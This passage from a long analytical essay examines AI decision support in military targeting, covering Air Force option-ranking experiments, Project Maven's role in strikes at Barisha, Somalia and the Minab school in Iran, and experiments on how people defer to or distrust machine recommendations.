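The official article, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, came out in September and contains no figures for speed, errors or workload. In it, Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the sprint, says that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data supported the laboratory's findings, but gives no numbers. The laboratory's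 human performance specialists also collected workload data in July 2025, and the Department of War gave no figures then either. Workload matters because the software could reduce the effort of inventing plans but increase the effort of checking them. A crew might feel less busy because the program had done the hard work, or because the crew had stopped checking its plans.

### Six thousand options and one commander

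In the July 2025 sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent only ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. Nobody can review lists of that length during an attack. To shorten them, the programs ranked their recommendations, and the battle managers chose from the ranked list.

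Finney told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". In the same article, Ohlund describes a more advanced arrangement in which the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations, and the person will "just make some final decisions". A commander could still refuse every option, but he could choose only from those he is shown, and the people who designed the ranking would already have made part of his decision.

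In an invented example, a program ranks two possible attacks on a target in a village. One pair of jets can attack in 5 minutes, with a forecast of 0.4 civilian deaths, meaning four deaths on average in ten such attacks. A second pair would take 12 minutes, with a forecast of 0.1 deaths. The program gives each attack one penalty point per minute of delay and 20 per expected death, then ranks the attack with the lower total first. The fast attack scores 5 + 8 = 13 and the slow one 12 + 2 = 14, so the fast attack comes first. If each expected death adds 30 points instead of 20, the totals are 17 and 15, and the slow attack comes first.

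The ranking changes if the penalty for a death is set above about 23 points. Whoever set it at 20 decided that avoiding one expected death was worth at most 20 minutes of delay. In the orchard example, the battalion commander made that kind of judgement knowing how much danger his patrol was in. Here, a programmer may have made it months earlier for every village. If the screen shows only the highest-ranked option, the commander won't know that a slower, safer attack was available.

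Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the programs ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. That is the right aim, but a commander's intent is usually a short written statement, which may tell the staff to stop an enemy column and protect the town without saying how many minutes of delay are acceptable to protect the town. Somebody has to turn the statement into numbers, or a language model has to interpret it, and the commander should see those numbers or that interpretation before the program ranks anything.

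Staff officers have always filtered options too. The crews in Claude's account offered three after 16 minutes, and they had surely thought of others and dropped them. In DefenseScoop's report on the May 2026 experiment, Ohlund says that a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack but prepares the options for a general who does, and he wants computers to do that preparation. A program that evaluates 300 options may well find a better one than a tired officer who considers five. But the general can ask the officer what he left out, and over months he learns which officers are too cautious and which always propose the same aircraft. DefenseScoop reports that the programs often explained their choices too, which made battle managers more confident. These explanations will help only if they also cover the options that the program rejected. If every headquarters uses the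 same program, they will also all miss the same options.

A program can safely remove plans that won't work, such as one that uses an aircraft without enough fuel to reach the target. Many of the 300 solutions are probably also small variations on a few ideas, and the program could group them. Filtering becomes a problem when the program removes a workable option because it scores badly on something that a commander might weigh differently. A screen could instead show the fastest plan, the one with the lowest forecast of civilian harm and the one with the least risk to the crew, and always include the option to wait. It should also show how many options the program removed and why. Commanders have time to think about each of four choices, whereas they tend to accept a single recommendation, a tendency that other researchers have measured.

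The Air Force could test its filters without a new sprint. After an exercise, it could give commanders an afternoon to review the options the programs had removed, and count how often they preferred one of those to the attack they had ordered. If they often did, the commanders themselves should reset the penalties.

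## Project Maven from drone video to the Iran campaign

Unlike the programs in the Air Force's sprints, which proposed attacks in simulations, software from Project Maven has contributed to real attacks. The Pentagon began the project in 2017. The software detected a vehicle in Syria that American helicopters then attacked, and staff used it to prepare targets for the 2026 campaign against Iran. Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of it in 2026. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of her book, that the project's budget is classified and that the project has been beyond the reach of freedom-of-information requests for years.

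### From a white dot to a proposed strike

Maven started with the narrow job of finding objects in drone video, because American drones were filming more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project, wanted software to check the video as well. A start-up charged $120,000 to train a program on unclassified drone videos, and the program put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

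Developers train such a program on thousands of images in which annotators have outlined and named trucks, buildings and people. The program then scores each new shape by how closely it resembles each kind of object, and marks the ones that score above a threshold. If the developers lower the threshold, the program finds more real trucks but also marks more boulders and sheds as trucks.

Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. A program with that error rate can still find nearly every vehicle. For example, a drone might film 1,000 vehicle-sized shapes in a desert, of which 20 are vehicles. If the program marks 18 of the vehicles and 25 of the other shapes, 58 per cent of its 43 marks are wrong. An analyst might still want it, because checking 43 marks is quicker than checking 1,000 shapes. In one raid, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom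 none of the human screeners had seen. Airwars has reported that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq.

Maven's other main part is a shared display. Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and direct an attack there. Google had supplied some of Maven's early algorithms, but decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Cukor took his idea to Palantir, whose data software American forces already used in Afghanistan. The resulting Maven Smart System combines the detections with satellite images, intercepted signals and other information from as many as 179 data feeds. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to send Ukraine the locations of Russian forces. The corps called these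 locations "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia, and sent 267 of them on its busiest day.

Developers later added large language models. Manson says these don't find objects in video but speed up the work that follows.

In the orchard example, Maven might have marked four people and a long object under the trees. An analyst would have accepted or rejected the marks, and the accepted ones would have appeared on the map with coordinates, earlier reports about the place and perhaps a proposed attack. But all four people would have been marked the same way, so somebody would still have had to distinguish the mortar team from the person walking away.

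The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) places Maven between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews, which have traditionally involved lawyers and commanders. So after a detection, an analyst has to accept it as a possible target, reviewers have to check it, and a commander has to approve the attack. In close air support, the controller also has to clear the release of weapons.

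### The vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most of the American sensors were pointed at the compound. According to *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, Manson's book reveals that Maven detected the workers' vehicle, which people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle.

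This strike resembles close air support more than any other publicly known to have involved Maven, because American soldiers were a few hundred metres away and their own commander asked for the attack.

The survivor, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, told the American radio network NPR that the three had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the road and "were having fun" when the helicopters arrived. He lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. His friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but has never released the results.

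Maven's part in the attack is less certain than the deaths, because Manson's is the only public account of it. Kraus thinks readers might wonder whether the project's leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated version of events. If they did, they would have wanted to tell stories like this one, in which Maven detected something people had missed, even though it ended badly.

Software that detects a vehicle shows only that a vehicle is there. If it is a tank, most of the identification is done, because civilians don't drive tanks, and only whose tank it is remains to be established. A car or van looks the same from above whether it carries farm workers or gunmen. To judge it hostile, somebody needs other evidence, such as weapons, a turn towards the troops or a refusal to stop when warned. In Shabibi's narrative, the commander calls in the attack immediately after the detection. Somebody must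 have judged the vehicle hostile in between, and the unpublished review may explain on what grounds.

A late detection can also mislead. If the software first marks a vehicle after it has been on the road for five minutes, the vehicle seems to have appeared suddenly in the middle of a raid. The display could correct this by replaying the earlier video, which might show the vehicle driving normally from the olive press.

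A commander called in this attack, so Shabibi's term "AI-powered attack" is too strong. But if Manson's account is right, the software changed the outcome. If people had kept missing the vehicle, the three men would probably have got home.

Maven played no part in the 2021 Kabul strike. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who wrote that the ten civilians killed there would have lived if nobody had delayed the use of AI on drone video. At Barisha, however, Maven found people whom the human observers had missed, and the attack killed two of them. Detecting more people protects bystanders only if somebody considers that they may be bystanders.

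### Civilian deaths in Somalia

To assess Maven's effect beyond the Barisha attack, Shabibi looked at Somalia, where the software arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by American special forces. In an article for Airwars, published in November 2026, he argues that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced and that there is no evidence it made strikes safer. The Intercept published a version under a blunter title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The number of American strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so outsiders can only compare the periods before and after the software arrived.

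A before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes made around the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Strikes without this rule could be expected to kill more civilians with or without Maven.

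Civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. If the risk per strike stays the same, four times as many strikes will kill about four times as many civilians. American forces carried out 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 under President Biden, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which cites The Guardian. Maven spread through the American military during Biden's term, yet there were far fewer strikes in Somalia, which suggests that the number depended more on the president's policy than on the software.

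A somewhat fairer test would compare civilian deaths per strike between March and December 2017, when the looser rules applied but Maven had not arrived, with those in the following nine months. However, the number of cases is small. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 37 incidents since 2007 in which it rates the reports of civilian deaths as fair or US forces have confirmed them, about two a year. Suppose three such incidents happened in the first nine months and six in the second. Even if the risk had not changed, at least six of the nine would fall in the second period about a quarter of the time. The result would also depend on whose count the researcher used, because Airwars puts the deaths at 91 to 167 while US forces have confirmed five.

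A rise in the first months would be especially hard to blame on Maven, because the special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". They found only later, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles.

None of this supports the opposite claim, that Maven saved lives in Somalia. Shabibi has a stronger case in saying that there is no evidence it did. The Pentagon is in the best position to find out whether it did, because it can look up which strikes used the software. It could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without Maven, for strikes made under the same rules, and let outsiders check the data. Even that comparison could mislead, because staff may have used the software more often in difficult cases.

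### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

By 2026 the system was much more capable and every American combatant command had it. According to Task & Purpose, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI in its operations against Iran to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". That averages roughly one target every three minutes. Manson says US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days.

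Stanley's statement is good evidence of the number of targets and of the military's use of AI, but it doesn't show that the military could not have attacked so many without AI. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". The 2003 invasion of Iraq supports her caution, because it shows that the US military could attack on roughly this scale long before Maven existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's figures for that war imply about 19,700 aim points in a month, or some 650 a day, compared with Stanley's 500 targets a day. The comparison is rough, because one target can have several aim points and many crews in 2003 were hunting for tanks themselves.

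The clearer change is that preparation is faster. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and check that they fitted the aims of the operation. People involved in a Pentagon investigation told the Los Angeles Times that, before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson also reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, including Anthropic's Claude. These figures describe how many targets the system can handle, not how many US forces attacked or how well anyone checked them. If a reviewer needs five minutes to look at a recent image of each target and read the reports on it, 1,000 targets a day would take 83 hours of work, or about ten people on eight-hour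 shifts. Reviewing 5,000 would take 417 hours, or about 52 people. If the number of reviewers stayed at ten, they would have about one minute for each target.

At that speed, people can accept targets with little idea why the software picked them. An army artillery targeter told Manson that he had been sceptical of the system at first, but after he came to trust it, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. How much this matters depends on how later reviewers understood his click. If it meant only that something looked like a tank and deserved more attention, his haste would have given them more mistakes to remove. But if they thought it meant a person had checked the target, they may have looked less carefully themselves. One man's recollection can't show how common the habit was in the Iran campaign.

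### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The strike was neither close air support nor dynamic targeting, because no friendly troops were nearby and staff had put the site on a list for the first day. A school building cannot move, so the target itself did not require a quick decision. The pressure came from the plan, as the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, according to the officials who spoke to the newspaper.

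No official findings were public by late November. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, the Pentagon gave the case to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers said he had submitted a first version of his report in April and that Central Command had held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon would not publish the report until after the November elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, wrote that the causes of the strike had still not been stated.

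The fullest account therefore comes from officials involved in the investigation who talked to reporters anonymously. They said that American intelligence had classified the site years earlier as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The school stood on land that had been part of the base, but by 2017 it had separate walls and entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the old classification into Maven, and the school appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

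The officials also said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it was not clear why they expected this. Like the B-1B crew who looked for strobes in 2014, they may have relied on a signal their equipment could not give. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

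CNN's sources gave a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different part of the system, or if they were so general that staff wanted something more specific. Engineers can add a warning if staff had none, but if staff dismissed one, a second may do little good unless it stops the target from moving forward until somebody has looked at a recent image.

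Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Such a check is therefore technically possible, but it might not have saved the school, because the most useful evidence, the analyst's note, was in a system that Maven may not have been able to read.

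The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have noticed the problem, but none of them reviewed the site. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and planners had also decided not to involve the team. Its work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. It is uncertain whether that would have exposed the error, but the team would have had reason to look for signs of civilians, such as a playground.

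The accounts support some claims about Maven much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Officials in the investigation say so; the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting database was out of date | The officials say so, and commercial satellite images show the changes to the site |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Anonymous officials in the Los Angeles Times; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
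| Staff ignored alerts about old intelligence | Three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, relayed by The New Arab |
| Maven chose the school without people | No published evidence |

Many articles on Minab repeat the same Bloomberg interviews and so add no independent confirmation. Some also word the claims more strongly. The Los Angeles Times version says that the school "emerged" as a recommended target after staff had put it into Maven, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that Maven recommended the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* is more careful and notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

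A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike on the school in Minab was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The mission's reasoning doesn't depend on what Maven did, since the duty to verify a target is the same whether or not staff use software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. The mission's report is not legally binding.

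### Whether a person still decides

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defends the use of AI by saying that it helps staff get through vast amounts of information while people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. This was his opinion rather than a description of the evidence, but nothing published contradicts it.

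Cooper and Petraeus are probably right about who decided, but this doesn't answer the complaint about over-reliance. The commander who approved the strike could have caught the error only if he had some source besides the record that listed the school as a military site. A stronger defence of Maven is that the record was wrong before it reached the software. Staff working from paper could have made the same mistake, just as people at Kunduz attacked a hospital on the no-strike list without using AI. But preparing the target list on paper would have taken hours, and somebody might have used part of that time to look at a picture of the site, though nobody can say how likely that was.

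General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group, have examined the same question in a joint project, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. The AI Now Institute claims that AI is transforming every aspect of war and that militaries are "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, says that several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, feed into one another, and that people tend to accept the results without corroborating them.

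Some critics measure the loss of human control by counting the steps that AI has taken over. *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, from the personal newsletter chorrocks, lists six steps: identify a target, locate it, filter out the unlawful ones, prioritise the rest, assign them to units, and fire. By its count, AI now performs four of these, and people keep only the legal filter and the authorisation to fire. The count depends heavily on how the work is divided. In the military's own six steps, filtering, prioritising and assigning all belong to the target step, which people and software share, while tracking and assessment, which the newsletter leaves out, are separate steps. The same software could therefore take over four of the six steps on the newsletter's list but two or three on the military's.

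A count also treats each step as either human or automatic. The artillery targeter formally controlled identification, and the software only made recommendations, if the test is what happens when the person does nothing, because a potential target presumably went no further unless he accepted it. Yet if he clicked "accept" without knowing why the software had marked anything, he contributed very little to the identification. The process at Minab was supposed to include both steps that the newsletter assigns to people, but the school was still on the list at the end.

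Khlaaf's description fits Minab better than the count does, because one error passed through the whole sequence, although it began with a stale record rather than a faulty algorithm. A long sequence is safer if a later step uses different evidence. For example, a program that can find vehicles in satellite images could also be trained to find football pitches and playgrounds. Staff could have run it on recent images of every supposed military base on the list and sent any base with a playground back to an analyst.

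## Experiments on people who approve a machine's recommendation

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post in which Admiral Cooper gave an assurance that people keep the final decision and wrote that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. If everything before the approval takes seconds, the person approving will be under pressure to decide in seconds too, and the approval is only as useful as that person's ability to notice when the machine is wrong.

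Several teams have shown people a possible target, given them a machine's opinion of it, and observed whether they followed that opinion. In one pair of experiments, people abandoned correct judgements when a machine that was answering at random disagreed with them. In others, soldiers took little notice of the machine or trusted it less than they trusted an officer.

### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

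*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few features and practised on five pictures with no time limit. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers they received advice from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer.

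Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. The advisers had more influence than this, because random advice matches a person's answer about half the time, which gives them no reason to change it. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser shared, participants changed their answer in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's response to an algorithm's advice varied with their experience of AI, which was scored from quiz questions, programming, use of AI products and how much they had heard about the subject. People with the least experience had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when the advice came from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate experience and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI overestimate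 what they know. This is plausible, but the fall at the upper end depends on few people, as only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing loses little by listening to advice. Participants seem to have understood this, since those who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

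Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with 702 people from the first survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of switching to a wrong answer on a machine's advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

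The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Kahn and her colleagues adjusted for this and think military training may explain the remaining difference, but they can't show that it does. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

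The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public ignored the difference. Kahn and her colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but an officer who reads that a product has passed its trials needs to know who ran them and on what kind of target.

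### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel much higher by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Eight aerial photographs then appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant had to say which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again, and then fire a missile or withdraw. The robot had warned that it could make mistakes. It did not analyse the photographs at all, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right.

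| | Students in a laboratory | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 135 | 423 |
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| First judgements reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgement, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
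| First judgements kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

When the robot disagreed, the online participants' final judgements were less accurate than chance. People reversed both right and wrong first judgements, and gave up the wrong ones more readily. Even so, the students' figures imply that they abandoned roughly half of their correct judgements when the robot disagreed. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

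The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people changed their minds. Online participants reversed their judgements in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. The text box is closer to what a headquarters would use.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from so much disagreement that the robot was faulty, but this would have been hard to do. A robot as accurate as the students, who were right 72 per cent of the time, would still have disagreed with them in about 40 per cent of rounds if its mistakes were independent of theirs. That is roughly five rounds out of 12, compared with six in the experiment. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they could not check the robot's record either. The online group rated the robot as better at the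 task than themselves. Anyone who believed that had good reason to defer to it, but was mistaken to believe it without evidence. A reviewer at a headquarters who never learns which of the targets he approved were wrong is in much the same position.

### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The participants with the most relevant background gave almost the opposite result. In two experiments published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close copy of an AI system that recommends targets. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike risked a lot of collateral damage, and the team found no automation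 bias.

The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", the reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Shereshevsky more cautiously describes the work as a single study with clear limitations. His caution is right, because a soldier can be warier of a machine than of an officer and still accept most of the machine's errors. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the number of wrong recommendations that participants rejected.

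Kahn and colleagues report aversion among the cadets too, saying the cadets rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same as the public. This figure probably doesn't measure distrust. It appears to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. If so, about nine in ten cadets who received correct advice kept their first answer, most likely because it was already correct and matched the advice.

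The harm distrust can do depends on what the machine recommends. An officer who doubts a proposed strike and refuses it may leave an enemy alive, but one who doubts a warning may kill the wrong people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. As an example of too much trust, Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The system's automated identification was partly at fault, and so was the operators' habit of relying on its automatic settings.

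An Australian experiment found no evidence that people trusted a machine's labels too much or too little. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared near the gunner's colleagues, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees made only 972 decisions in total, so an effect of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the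 finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see.

That limit may explain much of the difference from Holbrook's result. The Australian trainees could watch a man's hands for 20 seconds and see whether he was holding a rifle or a camera, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a photograph shown for less than a second. The observer in the orchard example is in the trainees' position, but a commander who sees only a marker and a label on a map is closer to that of Holbrook's participants, however experienced he is.

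People's own accounts of how much they trust a machine are a poor guide to how much it influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study that compared robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the robot blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, but they might also have done so if the robot had persuaded them without their noticing.

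### How far students can stand in for crews

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real targeting, and they want the work repeated with military and police personnel. The experiments support the general claim that people who are unsure, and who think a machine is competent, tend to defer to it. They do not show that a terminal attack controller would reverse 58 per cent of his judgements. The cadets' results suggest that training or selection can reduce this tendency considerably, though cadets are students too, and none of them was responsible for anyone's life during the survey.

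Unlike the participants, trained crews know their equipment, have other sources to consult, and have colleagues who can object. But they also work when they are exhausted, as at Kunduz, and they learn their profession's mistaken beliefs, as the B-1B crew did about the strobes.

The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, so their answers can't show how a reviewer behaves after accepting 300 good recommendations in a row. He may well check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch, but it may also make him worse at catching them.

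### Five times as many recommendations

A reviewer's workload matters as much as his attitude to the machine. In a hypothetical example, he receives 12 recommendations an hour and spends five minutes on each. One in ten is wrong, and he catches 80 per cent of those. On average, he receives 1.2 wrong recommendations an hour and misses 0.24 of them, or about one every four hours.

The number of targets then rises fivefold to 60 an hour, the same factor by which language models reportedly increased Maven's capacity. He now has one minute for each. If he catches 40 per cent of the errors, he misses 3.6 of the six that reach him every hour, or one every 17 minutes. That is 15 times as many as before, because five times as many errors arrive and he is three times as likely to miss each one. The share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 2.2 to 6.3 per cent.

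The table compares this with other ways to handle the 60 recommendations. It assumes that he never rejects a correct one.

| Arrangement | Correct recommendations approved per hour | Wrong recommendations approved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 arrive; one reviewer, five minutes each | 10.8 | 0.24 |
| 60 arrive; one reviewer, one minute each | 54 | 3.6 |
| 60 arrive; he checks 12 for five minutes each and approves 48 unread | 54 | 5.04 |
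| 60 arrive; he checks 12 for five minutes each and 48 wait | 10.8 | 0.24 |
| 60 arrive; five reviewers, five minutes each | 54 | 1.2 |

With these figures, checking every recommendation hurriedly catches more errors than checking a fifth of them properly, as long as a one-minute check catches more than 16 per cent of errors. A better machine would also help, but its error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to under 0.7 per cent for the hurried reviewer to let through as few errors as he did at the start.

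The figures of 80 and 40 per cent are guesses, and the experiments don't show the real values. A headquarters could measure its own rates by including deliberately false recommendations in an exercise at both speeds and counting how many the reviewers approve.

Armies, by contrast, tend to use the software to save staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team with Maven did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Most of the 2,000 were presumably not checking targets, but any of them who handled a file might have noticed something odd in it. Shereshevsky thinks the growing number of targets is a more serious danger than automation bias. As an illustration, he compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that proposes 50 a day.

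Early press reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve each person proposed as a target in Gaza by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence commanders chose to require. If commanders require less confidence, the reviewer has more wrong recommendations to catch.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

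Making people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's advice clearly isn't enough of a safeguard. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and Holbrook's all judged first, yet Holbrook's still reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed. The rule may help somewhat, since neither team had a comparison group that saw the advice first. It would be more useful to record the first judgement and send any disagreement with the machine to a second person, instead of leaving the first person to decide whether to change his mind.

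Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to pause and think before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals and were in no danger while they paused.

The evidence for giving reviewers more information about a recommendation is mixed. When the Israeli participants got more detail, the gap between their trust in the system and in human officers disappeared. According to the abstract, explanations also made them evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But these findings mainly show that detail makes wary soldiers more willing to approve, which is an improvement only if the recommendation is sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs push people to verify the output, while simplistic or mentally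 demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

The age of the data is simpler to show than an explanation, and a reviewer who sees that an image is old can ask for a newer one. The case for showing it comes from failures such as Minab, not from these experiments. The reports about Minab also suggest that staff may ignore a warning that doesn't block the target from being approved.

None of these teams tested a separate human challenger, the "red-teaming" proposed after the Kabul strike. But Holbrook's robot was in effect a challenger with no evidence, and it made people's judgements much worse. A challenger should therefore have to cite something others can check, such as a newer image or an address, preferably from a source other than the screen everyone else is watching.

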